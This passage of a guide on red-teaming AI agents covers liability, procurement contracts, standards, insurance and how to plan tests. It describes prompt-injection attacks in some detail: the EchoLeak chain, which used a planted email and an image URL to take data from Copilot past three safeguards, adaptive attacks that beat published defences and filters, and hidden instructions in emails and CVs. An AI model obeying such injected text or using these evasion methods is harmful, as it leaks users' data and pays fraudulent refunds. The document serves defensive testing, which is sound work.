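The Texas defence covers only penalties under that state's AI act, so developers may still worry that their test reports will be used against them in private lawsuits. Suppose the shop-assistant maker's red team reports in March that hidden instructions can close accounts, the maker does nothing, and an attacker deletes the customer's pictures in June. If her lawyer obtains the report, it would show in an American negligence case that the maker knew of the danger, whereas a maker that had never tested could at least claim it did not know. In many states, a jury that found conscious disregard for safety could also add punitive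 damages.

The objection has some force in negligence cases, but ignorance is a poor defence even there, because a court can ask what the developer should have known. Ignorance is no defence in an EU strict liability case, because the owner of the pictures has to prove a defect but doesn't have to prove that the maker knew about it.

Having no records gives the maker one advantage in the EU, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the maker has. A court could not presume a defect merely because there was no test report to disclose. But the maker would have no records to rebut the other presumptions. If it had tested and then deleted or withheld the report, it would be worse off, because failing to disclose it would itself lead a court to presume a defect.

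Developers sometimes ask a lawyer to commission the test, hoping to keep the results confidential. This may work for some legal advice in the United States, but Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries, communications with a company's own lawyers are not confidential in court. A developer also generally cannot use a test to prove it took care while refusing to show the results.

In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence or a defect, and the EU directive has a similar rule about updates. The test report that led to the repair may still be evidence, but it will do the developer much less harm if it also records what the developer changed, when it made the change and how well the same attack worked afterwards.

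A developer that finds more problems than it can fix is in the hardest position, because every unfixed problem on its list is evidence that it knew about the weakness. It can reduce that exposure by fixing the most harmful problems first and recording why the others can wait. Some fixes are also simple. For example, if the developer cannot stop the model from obeying hidden instructions, it can remove the assistant's ability to close accounts until it has a better solution.

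## What customers, suppliers and insurers ask for

Liability alone gives a small developer too little reason to prevent a loss larger than its own assets, but a customer can refuse to buy until it has seen a test. Suppose the shop-assistant maker offers its agent to a bank to read customers' emails about disputed card payments and refund the smaller ones. No statute requires the maker to try to trick the agent into paying undeserved refunds, but the bank has good reason to ask for this test because DORA keeps it responsible for the technology it buys. If the maker signs a contract that includes the test, it becomes legally bound to carry it out.

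### The questionnaire

The bank will probably start with a security questionnaire. *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment* (2024), a guide from FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, begins with the bank analyzing how it plans to use the product. The result points to one of three levels of due diligence, which determines the questions the supplier receives. An agent that pays out money would presumably get one of the stricter levels, however small its maker or model.

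*Third Party AI Vendor Risk Assessment* (2026), a template for banks, suggests asking about tests for prompt injection, extraction of personal data, jailbreaking, and inputs altered to make a model err. It also suggests asking whether the supplier has done any red teaming and whether the bank can see the results. The most important question, according to the template, is about updates. A bank can't assess a change to the model if the supplier doesn't announce it. This is one website's template and doesn't show what banks actually send.

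Some of the questions a bank asks an AI developer come from the bank's own checklist. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the US Treasury's framework includes a matrix of 230 control objectives, sorted by a bank's stage of AI adoption. A bank using this matrix can't meet every objective alone, so it will pass some of them on to its suppliers.

The maker could truthfully answer "yes" to a question about red teaming after a single afternoon of it. The bank would learn more from a short summary of which version the testers attacked, what access they had, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and what the maker repaired. The full report may contain working attacks, so the maker could show it to the bank under a confidentiality agreement. The maker should also check its answers carefully, because many contracts incorporate them, and a wrong answer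 can then be a breach of contract.

Government buyers may do the testing themselves. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. An agency without access to the model or its code must test it another way, such as by querying the service and studying the answers. The product's maker would benefit from running such queries before the agency does.

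### The contract

The bank could borrow contract terms from the model clauses that the European Commission supports for public buyers. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other systems. Private companies can adapt them clause by clause, according to Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*. Handling refunds is not a high-risk use, so the light version would fit the agent. A cautious bank might still prefer the full version, and the AI Act does not prohibit it from asking for that.

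The table compares the full version of the European Commission's model clauses, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), with points the developer should settle before signing.

| Subject | In the model clauses | What the maker should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before delivery, against metrics chosen in advance, and in the buyer's own environment on request | Which attacks, and what failure rate is acceptable |
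| Evidence | Test logs and signed, dated reports, due at delivery | How the bank will protect working attacks |
| Audit | Once a year, or after a substantial modification | Whether the audit includes the rented model |
| Flaws | Immediate correction, and notice to the buyer | What counts as a flaw, and how many days "immediate" means |
| Indemnity | Claims over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights | Who pays for undeserved refunds |

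The buyer pays its auditor and owes the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke the agreement. The buyer may publish the auditor's conclusions, which could hurt a small supplier more than losing the fee. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for its other work under the clauses, including testing, so it has to include the cost of testing in its price.

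Annex H of the clauses covers measures against attack, but it repeats much of the wording of Article 15 of the AI Act and leaves the buyer to describe the measures. If the bank doesn't fill it in, the maker has promised a resilient product without any agreement on who attacks it, how often or with what result. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critique of the revised clauses, uses the article on robustness and cybersecurity as its main example and concludes that "nothing has really changed". The criticism is fair, although a template for every kind of public AI purchase could hardly name the right attacks for a refund agent.

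The bank and the maker could write something more useful themselves. Before any release that changes the model, the standing instructions or the payment tool, a tester who did not build the agent would spend three days trying to get undeserved refunds by email. The maker would report each success to the bank within two working days, and would either fix the weakness or switch off automatic refunds before the release. The bank can check whether each of these things happened. The maker would probably break a stronger-sounding promise that the agent resists all attacks.

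The indemnity in the model clauses wouldn't cover most refund fraud, because the bank loses its own money and nobody claims that the bank infringed their rights. The bank would have to sue for breach of contract, and software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a bank that pays €60,000 a year and loses €400,000 to an attacker could recover at most €60,000. The bank could demand an uncapped indemnity, but this would be worth no more than the supplier's assets and insurance. Limiting total refunds to €5,000 a day in the program code would protect the bank better, provided that someone checks the refunds each day.

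After a year the bank decides whether to renew. By then the maker may have changed the base model twice, in which case last year's report no longer describes the current product. The bank should ask what has changed, which tests the maker has repeated since, and whether any attack has succeeded in real use. The bank also has the most influence at renewal, at least if it can still switch suppliers easily.

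### "Shall" and "should" in EN 304 223

A bank that doesn't want to design its own tests can cite a standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), or EN 304 223, contains baseline security requirements for AI models and systems of any size. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. It builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI cybersecurity and on guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The British code dates from January 2025 and is voluntary.

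ETSI's standard is also voluntary unless a contract makes it binding. The Estonian standards body, which sells European standards, lists no directive or regulation linked to it. Following the standard therefore doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, though following prEN 18282 may one day do so.

In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company can ignore every recommendation and still truthfully claim to meet the standard. ETSI divides the testing provisions as follows.

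| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers and operators make systems that withstand adversarial attacks | |
| Testing | Developers test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and operators test before deployment | Both use independent security testers |
| Results | Developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve | Developers share their test findings with operators |
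| Suppliers | Developers and operators do due diligence, and re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | They ensure that an external provider follows the standard |
| Updates | Developers provide security updates where possible | Developers test a major update as if it were a new model |

If the contract says only that the maker complies with EN 304 223, the bank is entitled only to what the middle column lists. The maker could use its own staff for the testing, share only the threats it couldn't resolve, and skip retesting when a new base model arrives. A bank that wants more has to name in the contract the recommendations that the maker must treat as requirements.

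The provisions require systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. A security assessment without such inputs would therefore leave a large gap. But the provisions don't use the term "red teaming", and as with Article 15, the maker could argue about the method. They also only recommend, with a "should", that threat modelling cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning.

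A developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, which includes both the maker and the company it rents from. The bank is a system operator. Developers must re-run evaluations on the released models they intend to use, so the maker can't just forward its supplier's published results. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system conforms.

### A certificate for the company or a test of the product

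Many customers ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. One control in the standard's annex requires the organisation to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems. An auditor checks whether suitable procedures exist and whether staff follow them, but doesn't run adversarial tests on the product.

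A certified company can therefore sell a vulnerable agent. Suppose its procedure is to run 50 stored attacks before each release. Staff run them every time, the agent resists all 50, and the auditor is satisfied, but a fraudster then succeeds with a wording that isn't on the list. The certificate is still useful because a company with a working procedure is more likely to add the new attack to its list. The bank should also check the certificate's scope and the statement in which the company lists the controls it applies and explains why it leaves others out.

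AIUC-1, a newer scheme for AI agents, includes tests of the product. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the scheme's security part involves adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks. BSI, the British standards company, audits the operational controls (governance, policies and processes). It describes the certification as combining adversarial testing with structured audit. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which suits a product whose base model changes often.

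This is better evidence for the bank than a management certificate, but it has limits. *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from the audit firm Schellman, describes the testing as thousands of adversarial simulations. General attacks may still fail to test the bank's own rule on which disputes qualify for a refund. The bank should ask whether the tested agent had the same tools and permissions as the one it is buying, and how many attacks of each kind succeeded.

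Most company publications about the scheme also come from firms with an interest in it. BSI and Schellman sell audits. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains to buyers why the certificate matters for customer-service agents, and Fin makes such an agent. This doesn't discredit the scheme, but the bank can't yet rely on independent evidence that certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks.

### What a developer can get from its model supplier

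The bank soon asks about the rented model, which the maker knows little about. The maker can pass on what the supplier publishes, such as the attack success rates in Anthropic's system cards. If the model is general-purpose, Article 53 of the AI Act also entitles the maker to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, whatever kind of system the maker builds. But the Act's minimum list for that information, in Annex XII, doesn't include adversarial test results. The maker depends on its contract for those results, or for special access to run tests, because the further duties to cooperate in Article 25 apply only to high-risk systems.

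Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's July 2026 amendment added AI models to the parts covered by Article 25(4). For uses listed in Annex III, the duty starts on 2 December 2027. The maker could rely on this duty if it added the credit feature, but not for refunds alone.

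The Act doesn't spell out what the supplier has to share. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) proposes a list for Article 15 that includes the scope of the supplier's testing, possible vulnerabilities, existing safeguards and new patches. Because attackers could use some of this information, Schnurr suggests publishing the harmless parts, sharing more sensitive parts in confidence, and showing the most sensitive only to an authority or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) doesn't by itself provide a legal basis for this last route. Schnurr also thinks a supplier may refuse requests for information that isn't needed for a specific obligation. On this view, a provider could ask how the model handles instructions hidden in documents, but couldn't demand every internal test report just in case.

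He would limit the duty further, to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Without these limits, the operator of a search engine that an agent consults might owe a written agreement to a company it has never heard of. This practical problem is real, even though a narrow duty would suit large suppliers and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared.

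Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so its wording requires the developer of the open model to cooperate with the recruiter. But the recruiter only downloaded the model and has no contract with the developer about a hiring tool, so on Schnurr's reading the developer owes it nothing. The recruiter can still run adversarial tests on the model itself, whereas a company that rents a model can test it only through the supplier's interface and under the supplier's terms.

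Article 25(2) applies when a customer becomes the provider by turning somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds a hiring tool on a licensed general-purpose system. Under the amended paragraph, the original provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

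This paragraph could also work against the shop-assistant maker. If a shop used the refund agent for hiring, the maker might have to let the shop's testers examine its product and share its list of known weaknesses with them. A clear exclusion in its terms would prevent that. Negotiators provisionally agreed in April to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, so the maker should also check the amended penalty rules.

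### What the supplier's terms allow

A supplier's terms may forbid part of the test the bank wants. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits bypassing its guardrails to make a model produce harmful outputs, for instance by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without Anthropic's authorisation. OpenAI's policies of January 2024 banned bypassing its safeguards, except for some research and for red teaming that OpenAI supported. Yet OpenAI's safety advice to developers has recommended that they red-team their own applications, including by prompt injection.

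The two positions are compatible if the maker tests only its own product. An email that tricks the agent into paying a fictitious refund in a test account produces a wrong payment request, which is probably not the kind of harmful output these policies are meant to prevent. Instructions for a weapon probably are, and if the maker tries to get them from the same agent, the supplier's automatic monitoring might suspend the account. The agent would then stop working for every customer. The maker should get written permission before running tests like that, and run its tests from a separate account.

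The bank's own testers need permission too. The maker can permit only the testing that its own supplier allows, so a contract that lets the bank "attack the service by any means" may grant a right the maker doesn't have. The maker should keep a copy of the supplier's terms as they stood on the day of the test, because suppliers change them often.

Suppliers can also make a benefit conditional on testing. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI products generate. For applications built on its Azure OpenAI service, its published conditions required the customer to use guided red teaming or a similar method to test whether the application reproduced other people's content. The customer had to keep the report and give it to Microsoft if a claim arose. A developer that skipped the test could lose the protection.

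A product maker that compensates a customer can rarely recover much of the money from the developer whose model it rents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used standard business terms that cap their liability at roughly the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the maker paid €4,000 for the model in that period and owes the bank €60,000 after an attack, it can recover about €4,000 at most, even if the model was the main cause of the loss.

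### Insurance

The maker may not be able to insure against the rest, because insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation. Even without an exclusion, such a policy would probably not have covered an undeserved refund, because it is a purely financial loss.

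Professional liability insurance matters more to the maker, because it covers customers' financial losses from faulty work. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including this one. It excludes almost any claim that arises from using or developing AI. A policy with such an exclusion would cover very little for a maker whose only product is an AI agent, so the maker should check for one before promising the bank that it is insured.

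Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, usually after assessing the product. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first and later only 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. A weakness present from the start might not count as a decline, so the maker should ask whether the policy covers losses from a successful attack even when the agent's general performance hasn't changed.

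AIUC links its certificate to insurance through Lloyd's. *AIUC-1* argues that insurance-backed testing gives the tester "skin in the game", since a lax test would lead to claims. This incentive is sensible if the tester bears part of the losses. But an insurer can also protect itself with low limits and wide exclusions, which cost less than careful testing, and AIUC earns more when more agents pass. The bank should therefore check the policy's limits and exclusions as well as the certificate.

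An insurer that asks about testing will expect accurate answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The parties agreed to cancel the policy, which left the manufacturer without cover after a ransomware attack. An AI developer that tells its insurer it red-teams every release, and then skips one, takes a similar risk.

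### How often buyers ask

No public survey seems to have measured how often buyers demand adversarial test results, but the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity survey covers a related practice. The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The Forum produces the survey with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security advice, and many respondents are executives of large organisations. An assessment may also consist of only a single form.

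The UK government's 2025 survey, which covered security checks in general, found them less common. Only 14% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, although just under half of large businesses had. The maker of the shop assistant can therefore expect detailed questions from a bank, but usually none from a shop with six employees.

### Good practice or paperwork

Contracts can spread good practice quickly. The bank can add a new attack to next year's test without waiting for a legislature, and when the maker fixes the weakness, the small shops that never asked about security get the fix too. Some evidence comes from ordinary computer security, where the British government has required certain suppliers to hold a basic certificate called Cyber Essentials since 2014. It reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, though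 some of that difference may be because careful organisations are more likely to get certified.

Suppliers often see customers' questionnaires as paperwork rather than a benefit. In a 2025 survey by Vanta, which sells software for proving compliance, about six in ten organisations said they spent more time proving their security than improving it. Vanta has a commercial interest in that finding, but the burden on a small developer can be large. If 30 customers each send a different questionnaire and each takes 20 hours, the developer spends 600 hours a year on them, about a third of one employee's working time. A large supplier has a department for this work and can refuse to change its standard contract, which a firm of 12 people selling to a bank usually can't do.

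The burden on a developer depends a good deal on what buyers ask for. Answering thirty yes-or-no questionnaires takes time and gives the buyers little information, while one good test report can serve them all. If a developer with 40 customers spreads the cost of a €20,000 test evenly over its prices, each customer pays €500. A bank among them would still need a few extra tests for its own refund rules, and it could pay for those itself.

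Even a well-written contract mostly protects the parties that sign it. An employer buying an AI recruitment tool has good reason to ask whether a doctored CV can fool it, because the employer could end up hiring the wrong person. It has less reason to ask whether the tool can be made to discriminate against older applicants, who have no say in the contract, unless it expects them to sue.

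## Planning and running a proportionate test

Two or three people can plan and run a useful adversarial test in a few working days. They should attack the whole application in a copy of its live environment, use both automated and human testing, and write down beforehand what result counts as a pass. The attack attempts cost little, and most of the budget goes to the time of people who know what the product is supposed to do.

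### Listing what the application can read, do and reveal

The team begins by listing everything the application can read, do and reveal. For each thing the application reads, the team notes who can write it, because outsiders could attack the application through any text they can write.

| | Shop assistant | Recruiter's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Emails, attachments, order records, refund rules | CVs, cover letters, job descriptions |
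| Who can write to it | Anyone with an email address | Applicants and hiring managers |
| Does | Pays refunds, answers customers | Ranks applicants |
| Could reveal | Other customers' orders, its standing instructions | Details from CVs used in fine-tuning |
| Worst plausible outcome | One trick, repeated, pays many undeserved refunds | Doctored CVs fill the shortlist, or older applicants vanish from it |

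Emails and attachments need separate entries if the application handles them differently, because a good result for one entry point is weak evidence about another. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, measured success separately for each place where an attacker can put text. Attacks by email succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through shared code snippets never succeeded against four of the models but succeeded 20.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

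The list should also cover the software that displays the model's answers, because it can leak data. Researchers at Aim Security found such a flaw, EchoLeak, in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. The attacker sent an employee one email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with the relevant files and followed the instructions. Its answer referenced an image whose web address contained the confidential data. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

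Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A filter looked for hidden instructions in incoming text, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links in a less common format. The browser blocked images from unknown sites but allowed them from a Microsoft service that could be made to fetch the image for the attacker.

A tester who sent prompts to the model and read its answers would have seen at most an odd image reference. The theft happened when other software displayed the answer, so a test had to include that software and record its network traffic to detect the theft. Testing each safeguard separately might not have helped much, because each one stopped the obvious version of the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The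 maker of the shop assistant could check for the same problem by opening the assistant's replies in the shop's own dashboard and watching for unexpected network requests.

### Choosing attackers and attacks

For each likely attacker, the team writes down what that person could gain, how often they could try and whether they would see the result. A customer who wants one undeserved refund might write three emails by hand, while a fraudster could send hundreds and would know at once which had worked. An applicant usually sends the recruiter's customer one CV per vacancy and never sees the ranking. But somebody who sells CV templates could practise on the open model for weeks and sell the resulting template to thousands of applicants. A hiring manager can try as often as they like and sees every ranking.

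A team with three days can't test every combination, so it should choose the two or three with the worst outcomes. For the shop assistant, these would probably be a fraudster seeking refunds by email and a customer seeking someone else's order details. The recruiter might choose the seller of templates and the manager who wants to exclude older applicants.

The team can use free lists from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to check that it hasn't forgotten a type of attack. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, updated in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded, so the ranking reflects practitioners' fears more than companies' actual losses. OWASP also has a separate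 list for agents, which the software company Respan says applies once a model can call tools, remember things between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The maker of the shop assistant should read both lists.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is more practical. It begins with threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), then groups its tests by application, model, infrastructure and data. The first three application tests cover direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, and that is a reasonable order for testing the shop assistant.

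The recruiter also needs the data tests. It could add a few invented applicants with unusual reference numbers to its fine-tuning data, then try to make the tool repeat those numbers. If one appears in an answer, the tool has leaked training data, as the training company Practical DevSecOps explains in its introduction to the guide. The fine-tuning is short enough to repeat for this test.

### Deciding what the attacker knows

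The result also depends on how much the testers know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who see the scores behind each answer, and those who see only the answer. One defence it studied, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions. An automated attacker beat MELON 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when it knew fully how the defence worked.

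A small team should usually tell its testers more than a real attacker would know. If the testers have the shop's refund rules and the assistant's standing instructions, they can spend their three days looking for weaknesses instead of guessing at them. They will succeed more often than a stranger would, so the test report must state what they knew. A team that wants a realistic rate can give one tester only an email address and compare the results.

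Before testing starts, the application's owner gives written permission, and so does the model's supplier if its terms require it. The test plan excludes any attempt to produce material that is illegal to create.

### Combining programs and people

Testing with a fixed list of known attacks can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. They used programs that write an attack, score the result and improve the wording, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

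Two of those defences rely on the standing instructions, which makes them attractive to a small developer. One marks off the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

Filters that inspect text for attacks did little better. The adaptive program got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, so the maker of the shop assistant may well want one, but it shouldn't treat the vendor's test results as its own.

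These experiments assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power because they were meant to test whether a defence could be broken at all. A fraudster is unlikely to spend €500 on computing to steal €20 once, but may do so if the same wording works at 50 shops. The high rates therefore don't predict how often shops will lose money, but they do show that a low score against a fixed list is a poor guide to how a defence will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying.

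Human testers remain valuable alongside the program. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it. But the testers' skill seems to matter more than how many there are. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a few skilled participants influenced the results disproportionately. Four of the five most widely effective attack templates each came from a single person. The fifth, which nine people used, placed harmless content such as a job application before the hidden command, so the recruiter should include that pattern in its test.

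Results from an earlier competition give the shop assistant's testers a good reason to spend most of their time on emails and attachments, although the models tested are now well over a year old. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models over a month, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping, finance and health care. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the gap was wider, at 4.2% against 36.8%.

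A sensible order is to replay known attacks first, then have a program adapt them, and give human testers the remaining time. Public collections can supply the known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues have published their testing software and 95 attacks that worked on an open model, although none of these worked on the closed models in the competition. Developers can also run the stored attacks automatically on each new version, an approach that *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) examines for prompt injection.

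Larger developers combine more methods. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, a public bug bounty, outside red teaming, and the company's own human and automated red teaming. By the usual formula, the model's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, a third of the EU's threshold, though later training added to that. A firm of 12 people can combine methods on a small scale, for example by including a €50 bonus for colleagues for each new way they find to get an undeserved refund.

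### What a clean result proves

Suppose the team makes 300 attempts to get an undeserved refund and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the team sets the probability of that result equal to 5% and solves for the true rate, *p*. For 300 attempts, *p* is 0.99%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts, which gives about 10% for 30 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. A single success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

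The same assumptions give an attacker's chance of at least one success in *k* tries:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| True success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the true success rate is 1%, a fraudster who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. If the rate is 0.5%, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails has a more than 99% chance. A product that passes by blocking all 300 test attempts could therefore still give a refund within a day to a fraudster who keeps trying.

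These formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is false when the attacker learns from failure. *IterInject* (2026) measured how much learning helps, using a program that rewrote its attacks after seeing how the agent responded. The program ran 248 cases against each of four Chinese models. Its first wording worked in 19 of the 992 cases (2%). With rewriting, its total successes rose to 635 (64%), and it needed about three rounds on average. A team that stopped after the first round would have reported a success rate of 2%.

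The formula can also exaggerate the danger. According to the news site VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, about eight tries would have given the attacker a 79% chance of success. It took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others almost impossible, so further tries at the hard ones achieved little. All 200 attempts failed against the same model in a restricted coding setting, which is another reason to test the application rather than rely on a figure for the model.

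Over a whole competition, the two effects can roughly balance. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model increased almost in proportion to attempts, without levelling off. For some models, successes rose faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it.

The team should therefore vary its 300 attempts as much as possible, because sending one hidden sentence 300 times mostly tests that sentence. It should also report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that an adaptive attacker broke within a fixed number of tries. In the same competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, yet participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

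### Setting the pass marks

The team sets its pass marks before it sees any results, and it needs a separate mark for each kind of failure. For example, the shop assistant needs one mark for wrong answers and another for undeserved refunds.

Suppose the assistant answers 2,000 emails a month and a wrong answer costs the shop about €10 in staff time and goodwill. If the shop can accept losing €200 a month, it can accept 20 wrong answers, or 1%. The average error rate matters here because ordinary customers don't search for questions that the assistant gets wrong. The team could test the assistant on 1,000 typical questions and pass it if at most four answers are wrong. With five wrong answers, the upper bound on the true rate would be slightly above 1%.

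For undeserved refunds the team has to start from the attacker's number of tries. Suppose a fraudster can send 100 emails before anyone notices, and the shop will accept a 5% chance that the fraudster succeeds at least once. The success rate per email must then satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)^100 ≤ 0.05

This gives a pass mark of about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts, 20 times stricter than the mark for wrong answers. To support it, the team would need about 5,800 attempts with no successes. Even then, the calculation would cover only attackers no better than the test program.

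Limiting the number of tries is much easier. If the code passes a customer to staff after three refund requests, the same 5% chance allows a success rate of 1.7% per email, and 175 test attempts without a success are enough. The limit must apply to something costly to replace, such as a paid order, because a fraudster can create new email addresses for free.

The team also has to consider repeat attacks, since a fraudster will reuse whatever worked. With a limit of €20 per automatic refund and 50 automatic refunds a day, the shop can lose at most €1,000 before staff review the day's payments. If 20 fraudsters a year each had a 5% chance of succeeding, the shop would expect about one such loss a year. It can compare that amount with the cost of more testing. A bank that lets the same agent refund €400 at a time would need a stricter pass mark.

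The team also needs a pass mark for genuine claims, like the one in the second refusal test in China's standard. That mark might require the assistant to pay at least 95 of 100 deserved refunds and refer the rest to a person. Reflection AI's reported results show the same tension between blocking bad requests and granting good ones. Its Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

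The recruiter can base its pass mark on the number of doctored CVs it expects. Suppose five applicants for a typical vacancy have doctored their CVs, and the recruiter will accept doctoring getting someone into the top five in one vacancy in 100. Each doctored CV may then succeed at most 0.2% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 attempts without a success to support that figure. The recruiter could combine 50 different tricks with 30 CVs, though the result would be better evidence about those 50 tricks than about an untested one.

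To check for unintended age bias, the recruiter can submit each CV twice, changing only the age, and set a limit on the average change in rank. This test has no attacker, so it doesn't need to account for repeated attempts. But a manager who wants to exclude older applicants can keep rewording the request, so a test for deliberate misuse needs an adaptive attacker and a minimum number of attempts that the tool must withstand.

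### Running the test and counting successes

The test copy should have the same model version, standing instructions, filters, tools and screens as the live product. It should contain only invented customers or applicants, and its payment tool should record each refund without paying it. If the live product blocks a sender after several suspicious emails, the team can turn the block off to measure the success rate per email, then test the block separately.

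Keeping the model the same can be difficult. In Anthropic's products, a classifier can redirect a request from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 include this behaviour. A company that rents a model should ask whether its supplier does anything similar and log which model produced each answer.

The team also has to log whether the agent read the attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on an agent that worked in five steps succeeded 60% of the time when the hidden text appeared at the first step and never when it appeared at the fifth. The study separates cases where the agent read the text and ignored it from those where it finished its work before reaching the text. If a shop assistant never opened an attachment, the test does not show that it would resist the instruction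 inside, and it might open the next attachment.

Each promising attack is worth running several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it once has a one in two chance of missing it, but three tries reduce that chance to one in eight.

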